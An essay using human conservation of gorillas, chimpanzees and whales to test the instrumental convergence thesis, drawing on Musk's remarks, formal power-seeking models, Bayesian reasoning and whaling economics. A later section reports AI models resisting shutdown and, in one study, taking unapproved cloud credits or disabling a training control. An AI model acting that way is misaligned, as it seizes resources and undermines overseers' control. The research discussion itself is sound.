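# Human conservation of other species as evidence about instrumental convergence

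## The argument from conservation and the terms it uses

Humans could wipe out most of the large animals on Earth, but they use land, money and police work to keep some of them alive. This interests writers on artificial intelligence (AI) because it is one of the few known cases of a far more capable species deciding what to do with less capable ones. The case bears on *instrumental convergence*, the thesis that some means, such as resources and power, are useful for almost any goal, so many capable agents are likely to pursue them. If the thesis is right, one might expect a species as powerful as ours to take all of the gorillas' forest. Humans have taken much of it, but they also guard some of what is left. People disagree about what this protection shows, and about whether it hints at how a *superintelligence*, an AI far more capable than any human, would treat us.

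### Musk's chimpanzees

Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, made the argument in episode *#2404* of The Joe Rogan Experience (31 October 2025). Humans could "annihilate all chimps and all gorillas" if they set their minds to it, he said, but they do not. According to Speak's transcript, he acknowledged that people have encroached on the apes' land but said that they also try to preserve the habitats, and that "in a good scenario" an AI would do the same with humans and would care about their happiness.

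A few minutes earlier, Musk had told Rogan that the chance of a *Terminator* ending, in which the machines turn on their makers, was not zero. Before that, he had said that nobody would control a superintelligence, any more than a chimp controls humans. He later used the chimpanzee again, this time as a reason for hope.

Musk had already made the hopeful version of the argument in April 2023, in an interview with Tucker Carlson, then a Fox News host. The Associated Press covered the interview in *Elon Musk says he will launch a ChatGPT rival called ‘TruthGPT’* (2023). Musk said that humanity could hunt down all the chimpanzees but does not "because we're actually glad that they exist", as the newsletter Botified quotes him. He thus gave a motive, which the Rogan version leaves out and on which the argument depends heavily.

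The comparison came up again in February 2026, in the Dwarkesh Podcast's *In 36 months, the cheapest place to put AI will be space* (2026), this time as an objection. Musk had been arguing that an AI with the mission of understanding the universe would want to see where humanity goes next. The host, Dwarkesh Patel, replied that humans are trying to understand the universe too, and they are not expanding the chimpanzees' territory. Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees and have chosen not to exterminate them. When Patel asked whether that was the best case for humans, Musk turned to values, saying he thought that Grok, xAI's own model, would care about expanding human civilization. The comparison with chimpanzees supports, at most, human survival in a reserve, which is much less than Musk was hoping for.

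Later in 2026 Musk shifted his emphasis from preservation to lack of interest. *马斯克谈超级智能与具身智能* (2026), published by the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, excerpts his conversation with the biographer Walter Isaacson, which aired on 20 October. Musk compared people under a superintelligence to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, which humans watch from a distance and do not try to rule. Asked whether such a machine would want to govern us, he said that it probably would not care, just as humans leave the chimpanzees alone in their forest, according to 新智元's *马斯克：人类在ASI面前是黑猩猩，未来所有钱和工作都将清零！*. By December he had extended the comparison to aliens, as 凤凰网 reported in *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落”* (2026). He suggested that perhaps they have seen us and moved on, like a boat passing an island of chimpanzees.

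This argument is different from the one Musk gave Rogan, and weaker. People who preserve a habitat want the animals to be there, while people who merely have no wish to run the animals' lives may still want the timber. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who warn that superintelligence would probably be fatal to humanity, start from the same indifference but reach the opposite conclusion. "The issue is not malice, but indifference," they write in *Instrumental Convergence*, part of the online companion to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An AI that was indifferent to people would still have uses for the things people live on.

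Musk has also drawn a more pessimistic lesson from how humans treat other species. In a 2018 interview, which Axios reported in *Elon Musk*, he said that when *Homo sapiens* became much smarter than the other primates, it "pushed all the other ones into a very small habitat". He added that few mountain gorillas, orangutans and chimpanzees remain, and that even their jungles are so confined that they resemble big cages. He called this "one possible outcome for us".

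The warning and the hope rest on the same history. Humans took most of what the apes had and then began to protect what was left, so a speaker can support either view by choosing where to end the story. The protection has only partly succeeded. Chimpanzees and gorillas are still endangered, and many less famous species continue to decline without anyone protecting their habitat.

### Final values, instrumental values and convergence

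An agent has a *final value* (often called a *terminal value*) when it wants something for its own sake. It has an *instrumental value* when it wants something because that helps it get something else. A logging company values a forest instrumentally, for the price of the wood. Someone who would be sorry to learn that a forest they never planned to visit had gone values it finally. One person can value a forest in both ways at once, which is part of what makes conservation hard to interpret. The same park ranger and fence may be there to protect the tourist trade or to protect the gorillas for their own sake.

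According to the *orthogonality thesis*, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom named in a 2012 paper, more or less any final goal can accompany great intelligence. Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, glosses it as the claim that intelligence and final goals have no intrinsic relationship. A system that reasons superbly about means might want human welfare or, in Bostrom's stock example, as many paperclips as possible. Under this thesis, one cannot argue that a superintelligence will be kind, or that it will be ruthless, just because it is clever. In particular, the fact that humans are the cleverest primates and also run gorilla reserves does not show that the cleverness produced the reserves.

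Instrumental convergence is the idea that some of a superintelligence's behavior can be predicted even if it could want almost anything, because many different goals require the same means. Tarsney credits its most prominent statements to the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, in 2008, and to Bostrom's paper. Yudkowsky and Soares explain it with the example of motorists. An observer at the roadside cannot guess where each driver is going, but can safely predict that nearly all of them will stop at some point for fuel, which is a convergent instrumental goal for drivers.

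Bostrom's definition, which Tarsney quotes, combines a claim about what would be useful with a prediction about what agents will do. The claim is that attaining a convergent instrumental value "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" for a great many final goals and in a great many situations. The prediction is that such values are therefore "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". The usual candidates are survival, resources, information, greater intelligence, open options, and the protection of one's final goals from tampering. An agent that wants paperclips, for example, will get fewer of them if somebody rewrites it to want something else. Tarsney notes that most of these candidates can be classed as power. The philosopher David Thorstad distinguishes both the claim and the prediction from a stronger claim, that agents will pursue such means until they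 have permanently disempowered humanity.

Tarsney also states the idea mathematically, which helps with the gorilla case. His agent moves through a decision tree, a branching diagram of choices and chance events, until it reaches one of a finite set of outcomes. A utility function *u* assigns each outcome a number between 0 and 1. A strategy's *expected utility* is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the probability of reaching that outcome, and the agent follows the strategy with the highest expected utility. To represent our ignorance of what the agent wants, Tarsney supposes that *u* is drawn at random. The draw must not favour any outcome in advance, so swapping the numbers of two outcomes must give an equally probable function. It must also give every region of the space of possible functions some chance of containing *u*. Roughly, something is a convergent instrumental goal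 if an agent with a randomly drawn *u* is more likely than not to pursue it.

The thesis concerns *most* utility functions, so it allows for exceptions. Yudkowsky and Soares, who are as alarmed as anyone, say the same of their phrase "almost any goal", and they don't think it impossible for a superintelligence to care deeply about people. Mathematically, *u* can also give its highest number to an outcome in which the gorillas are alive and the forest is standing.

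### Three readings of the guarded forest

In its boldest form, the argument is that conservation refutes instrumental convergence. Humans are the most capable agents known, and they could take everything from the apes but have not done so. Therefore, capable agents do not converge on taking everything.

Human conservation does not refute the thesis, because a claim about most possible agents can survive an exception. In Tarsney's terms, humanity is a single draw, and hardly a random one. One can fairly reply that it is the only draw at this level of ability that we have been able to observe, and that one case is better than none. But conservation is less of a problem for the thesis than it first appears. A charity whose only aim is to keep gorillas alive will raise money, hire lawyers, build relationships with ministers and buy land. It pursues resources and influence as eagerly as a mining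 company does, because it wants the gorillas to live. Instrumental convergence concerns what is useful for achieving a goal. Whether an agent will spare a particular species also depends on how much the agent values the species for its own sake, and on whether that value and the species' usefulness together outweigh the net gain from taking what the species needs.

A more modest reading is that gorillas are among the things humans value for their own sake. This is the natural reading of Musk's remark to Carlson that we are glad chimpanzees exist. If it is right, the instrumental convergence thesis is unaffected. Resources help humans get nearly everything they want, including a world with apes in it, so they give up some land to have that world. The orthogonality thesis permits this value, as it permits any other. But on this reading the example offers little reassurance about AI. It shows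 that an agent that values a weaker species will tend to spare it, which few people doubted, and leaves open whether an artificial agent would have any such value.

Others argue that people protect gorillas because people do not consistently maximize anything. They want cheap palm oil one day and are moved by a wildlife film the next, and no single ranking of outcomes explains both. Instrumental convergence describes agents that pursue their goals steadily and well, so human leniency towards the apes may be weak evidence of how such agents would behave.

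These last two explanations are distinct, but people conflate them when they say that humans are obviously not maximizers because they spend so much on pandas. The spending does not show this, because an agent can maximize expected utility and still value conservation. Suppose an agent assigns a utility of 1 to an intact forest with gorillas, 0.6 to a half-logged forest, and 0 to a plantation with no gorillas, however profitable. It will always refuse the plantation, whatever the profit. It will also choose the half-logged forest for certain over a coin toss between the intact forest and the plantation, since the coin toss has an expected utility of only 0.5. This conservationist is a *coherent agent*, one whose choices fit a single consistent ranking of outcomes. As Tarsney notes, expected utility maximization is compatible with any ranking of final outcomes.

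This agent is not a *resource maximizer*, an agent that always prefers more resources and gives no weight to what is lost in taking them. People who cite the pandas have shown, at most, that humans are not resource maximizers. To show that humans are incoherent, they would need evidence of a different kind, such as circular preferences. Someone who prefers the intact forest to the half-logged one, the half-logged one to the plantation, and the plantation to the intact forest is incoherent, because no way of scoring the three options could give the preferred one a higher score in every pair. Someone who pays to protect a valley and then pays the same sum to have it cleared, having learned nothing new and with nothing else changed, is also incoherent. Caring about nature and being incoherent are separate properties, and an agent can have either, both or neither.

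The two explanations lead to opposite predictions about what happens as an agent becomes more coherent. If humans spare gorillas because they value them, then making human preferences more coherent would probably protect gorillas better. For example, humans would no longer fund both a national park and the road that ruins it. If gorillas survive only because humans want the land but don't consistently act on that, then a more coherent humanity would finish clearing it.

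## What instrumental convergence predicts about a weaker species

A gorilla reserve can count for or against instrumental convergence only if the thesis predicts what a strong agent will do to a weak species. It predicts less than people on either side tend to suppose. Its defenders have good arguments that resources help almost any agent, and a proof, within a simple model, that an agent with no concern for a place will take from it whenever it gains by doing so. These don't establish what an agent with some concern will do, which is the case people have in mind when they bring up gorillas.

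### Wanting money and robbing banks

Bostrom's definition combines a claim and a prediction, which Thorstad (2026) names separately in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. *Goal Realization* is the claim that things such as money or power would help with a wide range of goals. *Goal Pursuit* is the prediction that a wide range of intelligent agents are likely to pursue those things. *Catastrophic Goal Pursuit* is the stronger prediction that they are likely to pursue them so far that success would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity.

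Bostrom infers Goal Pursuit from Goal Realization. Thorstad denies that it follows, using himself as a counterexample. Money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. He admits that he sometimes compromises these values, but he would not abandon them even for a great gain. He does pursue money in the sense that he hopes to receive his salary every month. Very few people rob banks, and even fewer seek control of the world, which most people would not enjoy having.

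An agent may pass up something useful for reasons other than scruples. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow observes that a billion dollars would serve his ends very well, but he won't try to make it because he values the time it would take more than the money. Some people reply that a superintelligence would find everything easy, so it would make the effort. Gallow answers that a drawback is just something an agent does not want, so anyone who calls the drawbacks small has already assumed something about the agent's desires. He is right about boredom or distaste, but his answer is less convincing about wasted energy and the risk of failure. Those reduce an agent's chances of getting what it wants, whatever that is, and greater ability does make them smaller.

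The same claims can be applied to humans and gorillas, with gorillas in humanity's place. Conservation is consistent with Goal Realization, because the land under a reserve would be useful for farms, mines and houses, and protecting it means giving up those uses. It is also consistent with Goal Pursuit, since humans have long pursued land and timber in ways that harm the apes. Conservation could count as evidence against only the counterpart of Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, which says that a capable species would probably keep taking resources until the weaker one was wiped out.

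Conservation is a poor test of Thorstad's claim, because the claim concerns disempowerment, and humans can disempower a species without killing it. Gorillas in a reserve have no say in what happens to them. If an AI kept humans the same way, most people would call humanity disempowered, and many would call that a catastrophe. Reserves are therefore evidence that strong agents don't always destroy weak ones, but hardly any evidence against the idea that they take control.

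### A universe divided into regions

*Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals* (Benson-Tilsen and Soares, 2016) contains the formal model closest to the gorillas' situation, because the weaker party lives in a particular place and the agent decides what to do with that place. The model's universe consists of a finite number of regions, each in some state. At every step the agent chooses an action for each region, and the action and the current state together determine the region's next state. The agent also divides a stock of resources among the regions. Its options in each region depend on the resources it has sent there, and its actions may use up resources or bring in new ones. A resource can be fuel or a technique for turning one material into another.

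The agent scores each region only on the region's state when the agent stops, and it follows the feasible plan with the highest total score. It is *indifferent* to a region if it would give that region the same score in any state. In this model, an indifferent agent has nothing to lose by entering the region, though people often picture such an agent as one that stays away.

Whether an agent takes resources from a region it is indifferent to depends on what Benson-Tilsen and Soares call a *cheap lunch*: a plan for the region that always gives back at least the resources it uses and at some point yields more. Solar panels, for example, take energy to make and later return it. Their first theorem is a weak one. If the agent is indifferent to a region, and a cheap lunch there is compatible with one of its best plans, then at least one of its best plans takes something from the region.

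The second theorem is stronger. Let *V*₀ be the best total the agent can reach in all the other regions without taking any resources from this one, and let *V*₁ be a total it can reach with the resources from a cheap lunch here. If *V*₁ is greater than *V*₀, every optimal plan takes something from the region. The third theorem drops the assumption that the agent is indifferent to the region. Let Δ be the gap between the highest and lowest scores the agent could give the region, which is the most that what happens there could matter to the agent. Every optimal plan still takes something if *V*₁ is greater than *V*₀ + Δ.

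The three theorems guarantee only that the agent takes something. A government that sells a few hiking permits and otherwise leaves the gorillas alone has taken something from the forest, so it satisfies the theorems as well as a logging company does. To illustrate total stripping, Benson-Tilsen and Soares use a toy example called the Bit Universe. Each region is a row of cells that each hold a 0, a 1 or an X. The agent can burn a 0 or a 1 to gain a unit of energy, which permanently turns the cell into an X. It can also spend a unit of energy to turn a 0 into a 1. Its goal is to have as many 1s as possible, and it may give the 1s in some regions more weight than those in others.

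A small example with made-up numbers shows the mechanism. An agent's home region holds four 0s, and each 1 there would be worth one point. A forest region holds four 1s. If the agent leaves the forest alone, it has to burn two of its home cells to set the other two to 1, and it scores 2. If it burns the whole forest, it can set all four home cells to 1 and score 4. An agent that gives the forest no weight therefore burns it. If each 1 in the forest is instead worth *v* points, leaving the forest alone is worth 2 + 4*v* and burning it is still worth 4. Burning only part of the forest never beats both of these plans, so the agent spares the forest once *v* reaches one half, even if it values a 1 there less than a 1 at home.

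The forest in this example survives partly because it is already just as the agent would like. If it had held two 1s and two 0s, any agent that gave the forest some weight would have burned or reset at least one of the 0s. Benson-Tilsen and Soares prove more generally that an optimal plan leaves at most one 0 in a region the agent cares about, and they conclude that such an agent never leaves the region alone, whatever it values. An agent that cared about gorillas in this way would manage their forest to suit its own idea of a good forest, which might differ from the gorillas' idea.

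### Why an indifferent agent would not leave humans alone

Benson-Tilsen and Soares use the model to answer several writers who expected powerful machines to be harmless. One of them, the physicist Frank Tipler, thought resources were so abundant that such machines would leave humanity alone. But an agent can take the biosphere as well as the asteroids, even though space holds far more energy than the Earth. It will leave the biosphere alone only if stripping it would use more resources than it yields, a condition Benson-Tilsen and Soares think implausible. A square metre of land receives on the order of 10⁷ joules of sunlight a day, and the living matter on an average square metre holds on the order of 10⁸ joules more, about ten days' sunlight.

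An indifferent agent could also kill humans without touching the biosphere. If it took most of the sun's output, the Earth would freeze. People who had built one superintelligence might also build another, so the agent could find it easier to remove them than to guard against a rival forever. Gorillas cannot build anything that threatens humans, so humans can spare them without that risk. In this respect, the comparison with apes makes our prospects look better than they are.

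Mark Waser argued in 2008 that cooperation is useful for most goals, so intelligent systems would drift towards ethical behaviour. In the region model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this gains them more than taking resources by force. Benson-Tilsen and Soares accept that trade may well be the better option for a machine that is not much stronger than humanity as a whole. A much stronger machine would not have this reason to trade.

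Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, accepts the theorems but finds them unsurprising, because nobody doubted that an agent with no concern for humans would treat them badly. As an example, he writes that he cares little for the welfare of coffee beans and grinds them to powder every morning. For agents that do care about humans, he takes the third theorem to describe a familiar trade-off, in which they sometimes move resources out of one region to benefit another, as a finance ministry does. He finds no argument in the model for the much stronger claim that such agents are likely to take enough resources to disempower humanity permanently.

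He also points out that the weight on the human region comes from outside the model. Human designers could make it large, in which case the agent would move resources *into* the human region. This is a correct reading of the model but an optimistic forecast, because developers train today's systems and do not write such weights into them directly. Thorstad's own later paper describes an agent that was trained to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests, though he regards such failures as small ones in very simple systems. The weight on the gorillas' region is likewise an input to the model, and the theorems do not determine whether it is low or high.

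### What more power predicts

Tarsney thinks theorems of this kind give only limited support to instrumental convergence, because they assume a particular kind of world, with regions and rules for moving resources between them. His own definition uses only a decision tree and a randomly drawn utility function. He first sets out conditions on the draw, then adds that the agent must not value every outcome equally, because an agent that did would have no goals.

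Suppose the agent must choose between two branches of the tree, and some ranking places one above the other. The ranking is *weakly* convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to take the higher branch as the lower one. It is *strictly* convergent if a random agent is more likely to take the higher branch, and *absolutely* convergent if it does so with probability 1. In each case, this must hold for every way of drawing the utility function that meets the conditions.

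Tarsney then measures power by the *lotteries* (assignments of probabilities to outcomes) an agent can bring about. One branch gives more power than another if it offers all the same lotteries and more. Seeking power in this sense is strictly convergent because an agent that likes something on the smaller branch can also have it on the larger one, while some agents want what only the larger branch offers. If the larger branch extends the choice in every direction, as an all-purpose resource like money might, then convergence is absolute. Survival usually qualifies as well, because a dead agent is left with a single lottery, which a living agent could probably also get by doing nothing.

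Real choices are seldom like this. Most of them open some possibilities and close others, and Tarsney proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of branches and still be convergent. In a version of his example with four outcomes, one branch lets the agent veto any one outcome, and chance picks evenly among the other three. The other branch lets it boost any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving the rest at 1/6 each. An agent that would be happy with anything short of one disaster prefers the veto, which guarantees a good result, while the boost gives it only a 5/6 chance of one. An agent that cares about a single prize prefers the boost, because its chance of the prize is then 1/2 instead of 1/3. Without knowing which kind of agent is more common, nobody can say which branch gives more power in a sense that predicts behaviour.

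These problems matter less as an agent approaches *absolute power*, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any lottery over outcomes, so no other position is better for it, whatever it wants. Expected utility changes smoothly as the available lotteries change, so nearly absolute power is nearly as attractive. Tarsney therefore expects instrumental convergence to predict more about AI agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power than about agents in a crowded world like the present one, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things, such as a quiet private life.

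Humans already have something close to absolute power over gorillas, as one would expect of a capable species if that power was easy to acquire. But instrumental convergence does not predict how humans will use it. Absolute power is attractive to any agent partly because it lets the agent bring about the outcome it likes best, and for some agents that outcome is a forest full of gorillas. One agent's power, in Tarsney's sense, need not reduce another's. He imagines friends ordering a pizza who would all accept any request about the toppings, so each has absolute power over the pizza. When the parties want different things and will not give way, they compete for power at least to some extent. Tarsney leaves open when an agent would have reason to disempower the others.

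Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion with similar tools. He imagines a superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are drawn at random, and asks which choices she would be more likely to make than chance alone would suggest. In a single choice between two acts, she is no more likely to choose one than the other. In other cases, he finds that she is biased towards acts that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards choices that allow more choices later. He finds no general bias towards resources or survival. If Sia can either stop in safety or play Russian roulette, and each round she survives brings the same offer again, the bias towards more choices favours playing, even though it could kill her. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* disputes the case for keeping one's desires, arguing that instrumental rationality does not require it.

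Gallow and Tarsney disagree less than they seem to. Tarsney assumes that resources matter to an agent only because they widen what it can bring about. Gallow lets Sia also care about how she reaches an outcome, so she may prefer not to interrupt her calculation of π to collect atoms. Gallow thinks it is unclear whether his three biases would lead her to eliminate humans, because a world without other deliberating agents might present her with fewer choices. Similar reasoning applies to a weaker species. An agent that likes to keep its choices open has some reason to leave gorillas alive, since it can always destroy them later but may not be able to bring them back.

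### The sparing condition

From these materials one can put together a simple test. Take an agent that could seize what a species lives on, and compare its two plans. If it leaves the species alone, it keeps whatever use it gets from the living species. Call this *u*, which from here on no longer stands for a utility function. It also keeps whatever the species is worth to it for its own sake, *w*. If it seizes what the species needs, it gains *g* and pays a cost *c*, which covers effort, risk and any penalties that others impose. The agent spares the species when

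*u* + *w* ≥ *g* − *c*.

All four quantities appear in the argument about regions. The gain *g* is the difference between *V*₁ and *V*₀, the extra value that the region's resources make possible elsewhere. Δ limits the weight *w* in the third theorem. The usefulness *u* comes from the point that trade lasts only while it is worthwhile, and *c* comes from the reply to Tipler, which depended on whether the biosphere was worth the effort of stripping. In the toy example with the four-cell forest, *u* and *c* were zero, *g* was 2 and *w* was 4*v*, so the agent's choice changed at *v* = ½.

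Suppose that clearing a forest would bring in 10 units of value and cost 3, and that the living gorillas bring in 2. Humans will then spare the forest if they value the gorillas for their own sake at 5 or more. If better machines cut the cost of clearing to 1, that threshold rises to 7. If a new law instead adds a fine of 5 to the original cost, the threshold falls to zero, and even people who care nothing for gorillas will leave them alone. We therefore cannot tell from the gorillas' survival alone whether humans value them highly for their own sake (*w*), benefit greatly from them (*u*), or face a high cost of clearing the forest (*c*).

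Of these four quantities, instrumental convergence concerns *g*. If resources are useful for most goals, then *g* will be greater than zero for most agents, whatever they want. Neither instrumental convergence nor the orthogonality thesis determines *w*. Instrumental convergence also leaves *u* and *c* open, because they depend on the species and its surroundings. It leaves *u* open even though information is among the usual candidates for a convergent goal and a living gorilla is worth studying. Whether an agent learns more from a living gorilla than from a set of records, or from whatever it could build on the same land, depends on facts about gorillas.

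The bank and billion-dollar examples fit the same inequality. Thorstad stipulates that he would get away with the robbery, so *c* is small, and he leaves the bank alone because of something like *w*. Gallow has no moral objection to being rich, and he stays out of business because of *c*. In both cases *g* is large and the agent still does not take the money. Catastrophic Goal Pursuit amounts to the claim that, for a wide range of agents, *g* − *c* will exceed *u* + *w* when the weaker species is humanity. Anyone who defends it needs premises about all four quantities, and evidence that resources are useful supplies only one.

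The condition simplifies in two ways. It assumes an agent that weighs everything on a single scale, an assumption that the so-called coherence theorems try to support. It also treats taking as all or nothing, although humans took most of the apes' land and then stopped. The condition fits that history better when applied to one patch of forest at a time. While forest is plentiful, losing one more patch barely affects whether gorillas survive, so *w* for that patch is small. It is much larger once only a few patches remain, because the species then depends on each of them. An agent whose values never changed could therefore clear nine-tenths of the forest and guard the rest.

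### How far a gorilla reserve should change anyone's mind

Bayes' theorem, the rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, puts a rough size on all this. Let *H* be a hypothesis and *E* the evidence that humans, who could destroy the gorillas, protect some of them. Then

P(*H* given *E*) = P(*E* given *H*) × P(*H*) ÷ P(*E*).

P(*E*) is the overall probability of the evidence, averaged over the cases where *H* is true and where it is false. The figures that follow are illustrative, not measured.

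Suppose someone gives Goal Realization a probability of 0.80 before thinking about gorillas. If it is false, and resources are of little use for most goals, humans have less reason to take the forest, so the probability that they spare the gorillas is, say, 0.95. If it is true, the temptation is greater, but people may still value gorillas or have other reasons to leave them alone, so the probability of sparing is 0.90. Learning that humans spared the gorillas then lowers the probability of Goal Realization only to 0.72 ÷ (0.72 + 0.19), or about 0.79, because sparing was nearly as likely either way. For a larger fall, sparing would have to be much less likely if resources are useful. Replacing 0.90 with 0.50 would bring the result down to about 0.68, but the 0.50 is hard to defend, since the usefulness of land has no obvious bearing on how much people care about apes.

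The result is very different for the universal claim that capable agents *never* spare a weaker species. If it were true, humans would only appear to spare other species, perhaps because they have not yet cleared the last forests. We can therefore give this appearance a probability of 0.05 if the claim is true and 0.90 if it is false. Someone who began with a credence of 0.50 in the claim should lower it to 0.025 ÷ (0.025 + 0.45), or about 0.05. The reserve all but refutes the claim, but hardly anyone who writes about instrumental convergence holds it.

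The most important hypothesis lies between these two and holds that *most* capable agents, but not all, would take everything. Humans might be an exception, so human conservation of other species is not very surprising even if the hypothesis is true. If the probability of this evidence is 0.60 when the hypothesis is true and 0.90 when it is false, a prior of 0.50 in the hypothesis falls to 0.40. The size of the fall depends largely on how far one can infer the values of other minds from those of humans. Still, Tarsney remarks that a 50/50 chance of power-seeking in the first superintelligent agent would be more than enough to worry about, and 0.40 is not much better.

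Tests on AI models provide evidence that does not depend on human behaviour, though so far they cover shutdown and small grabs for resources, not the treatment of a weaker species. In 2025 experimenters reported that models resisted being switched off, but Rajamanoharan and Nanda replied that conflicting instructions might explain the result, a criticism that appears in *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026). Clearer instructions reduce such behaviour at most partly, according to *SurvAIval* (2026), while *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues that the case for a catastrophic difficulty with shutdown needs substantially more evidence. In the most direct test of the thesis, *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) gave ten models seven realistic computer tasks. Each task had an official route and a shortcut, such as taking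 another team's cloud credits without approval or disabling the control that was about to end a training run. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%, and two of Google's Gemini models accounted for about two-thirds of the 86. Blocking the official route raised the rate by 15.7 percentage points, while telling the models that success was critical had no comparable effect. This pattern looks more like models doing whatever the task requires than models seeking resources in general.

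## Sparing a species because it is useful or protected by others

An agent that doesn't value a species for its own sake may still spare it, either because the living species is useful (*u*) or because taking what the species needs is costly (*c*). Several arguments that a powerful AI would spare humans rely on one of these two terms. Whaling is a good test of the first, because even a whaler who cares only about profit has a reason to leave some whales alive so that he can hunt again next year.

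### When it pays to kill the last whale

Economists used to blame overhunting mainly on the lack of an owner, because a crew that spares a whale on the open sea only leaves it for the next crew. In *Profit maximization and the extinction of animal species* (1973) and a companion article in *Science*, the mathematician Colin Clark showed that even if one firm owned all the whales and nobody could poach them, the firm might still make the most profit by killing every one.

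The simplest version of the model needs three numbers. *K* is the number of whales the ocean can support, and *r* is the yearly growth rate of a small population with plenty of room. The discount rate, δ, is what the owner could earn on money invested elsewhere. Growth is *logistic*, which means that a stock of *N* whales grows by *rN*(1 − *N*/*K*) a year and stops growing at *K*. Suppose that the price of a whale is fixed and that hunting costs next to nothing. One more whale left in the sea then adds *r*(1 − 2*N*/*K*) whales to the yearly catch, while the same whale, sold and invested, earns δ of its price each year. The owner adjusts the stock until the two returns are equal, which happens at

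*N* = (*K*/2)(1 − δ/*r*).

Once δ is as high as *r*, the best stock is zero.

Suppose an ocean has room for 200,000 whales (*K*), and their numbers grow by up to 5% a year. An owner with a discount rate of 3% does best by keeping 40,000 whales, or 20% of *K*, and catching 1,600 a year. A stock of 100,000 would allow the largest steady catch, 2,500 a year, but the owner gains by selling the extra 60,000. The interest on that sale is worth 1,800 whales a year, while the catch falls by only 900. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner sells the last 40,000 too, because the interest is worth 2,000 whales a year and keeping them would allow a catch of only 1,600.

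A growth rate of 5% is reasonable for blue whales, though nobody knows the figure precisely. *Microeconomic framework for the economics of whales* (Onofri and Nunes, 2015) puts the maximum at perhaps 4 to 5%. *Evidence for increases in Antarctic blue whales based on Bayesian modelling* used sightings from 1968 to 2001 to estimate actual growth at 7.3% a year (range 1.4 to 11.6%), although the species' biology suggested about 4.3%. If 7.3% is right, an owner with a discount rate of 5% would keep about 16% of *K* instead of none.

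The logistic curve may also be wrong for whales. According to *Density dependence only affects increase rates in baleen whale populations*, these populations grow at nearly their maximum rate until they are close to *K*, and they are most productive at 69 to 87% of *K*, compared with 50% under the logistic curve. We can approximate this with the growth formula *rN*(1 − (*N*/*K*)⁵), which peaks at about 70% of *K*. If *r* is 5% and δ is 3%, an owner then keeps 58% of *K*, almost three times as much as under the logistic curve. The threshold for extinction is still δ = *r*.

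### What hunting costs change

Hunting is not free, and scarce whales take longer to find. Wacker (1987), in *Über die ökonomische Nutzung der antarktischen Bartenwale*, includes a cost per whale that rises as the stock shrinks. If *F*(*N*) is yearly growth, *p* the price and *h*(*N*) the hunting cost, the owner's condition becomes

*F*′(*N*) − *h*′(*N*)*F*(*N*)/(*p* − *h*(*N*)) = δ.

Because *h* falls as *N* rises, the second term adds to the return on leaving whales alive. Whales left alive breed, and they also make it cheaper to catch others.

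Suppose the cost of catching a whale is inversely proportional to the stock and equals the whale's price when a tenth of *K* is left. If the whales grow at 5% a year, the owner keeps 34% of *K* at a discount rate of 3%. At a discount rate of 5%, the owner keeps 25%, whereas the model without hunting costs left none. The stock never falls below a tenth of *K* at any discount rate, because below that level every whale sells at a loss.

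Sinn (1982), in *The Economic Theory of Species Extinction*, argued on these grounds that even a very slow-growing species need not die out. He gave two exceptions. Animals that herd together can stay easy to catch down to the last group, and a population can become too small to recover before hunting stops being profitable. Olson and Roy (1996), in *On Conservation of Renewable Resources with Stock-Dependent Return and Nonconcave Production*, proved that conservation can be worthwhile even if the discount rate exceeds the natural growth rate at every stock size, provided the stock affects returns strongly enough.

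Clark's extinction theorem allows for rising costs. It applies when even the last animal sells for more than it costs to catch. Extinction then follows if the discount rate is more than twice the population's "maximum reproductive potential", in the wording quoted in Struben's *Decision rules and assumptions in overexploitation of renewable resources*. Wacker applied this to a blue whale population growing at 4% a year and got a threshold of 8.16%. A private firm might well demand a return that high, especially if it feared that prices would fall or that regulators would close the hunt.

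Cropper, Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1979) showed in *The Optimal Extinction of a Renewable Natural Resource* that when the benefit from a catch is not proportional to its size, extinction is optimal only if the initial stock is small. An owner who would have conserved a healthy population may therefore find it best to wipe out one that earlier hunters had depleted.

Rising costs also fail to protect an animal that hunters come across while looking for something else. When Antarctic blue whales became scarce, the fleets turned to fin whales but still killed any blue whale they happened to see. In Wacker's model of the two species, if fin whales alone make hunting profitable, it can continue until the slower-breeding blue whales are gone. Similarly, a logging company with no interest in gorillas has costs that depend on the trees, so they do not rise as the gorillas get rarer.

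### What people protect and what the model would protect

The whalers left far fewer animals than Clark's owner would usually have kept. The sightings study estimates that Antarctic blue whales fell from 239,000 to about 360 in 1973, or 0.15% of the original number. No single owner controlled the hunt, so no fleet could count on later catching the whales it spared. *u* was therefore close to zero for each fleet, even though the living stock was worth a great deal to the fleets together.

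The law tries to protect every blue whale and gorilla, although both breed slowly. A profit-maximizing owner would instead take most care of animals that breed quickly, sell well and become expensive to catch when scarce, and would keep them in order to go on killing them. Conrad and Bjorndal (1991), in *Economics And The Resumption Of Commercial Whaling*, calculated that, with a high price relative to costs and efficient boats, the best stock in their model was 51,000 to 59,000 whales, which would support a catch of 1,600 to 1,750 a year. But the International Whaling Commission, which regulates whaling, has had a moratorium on commercial catches of any size since 1986.

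This mismatch is some evidence that harvest profits are not the whole explanation, but it does not show that people protect whales out of love. By the time of the ban, vegetable oils had replaced much whale oil and its price had dropped, so there was less to gain from hunting. Living whales also have uses that Clark's model leaves out.

### Services and options

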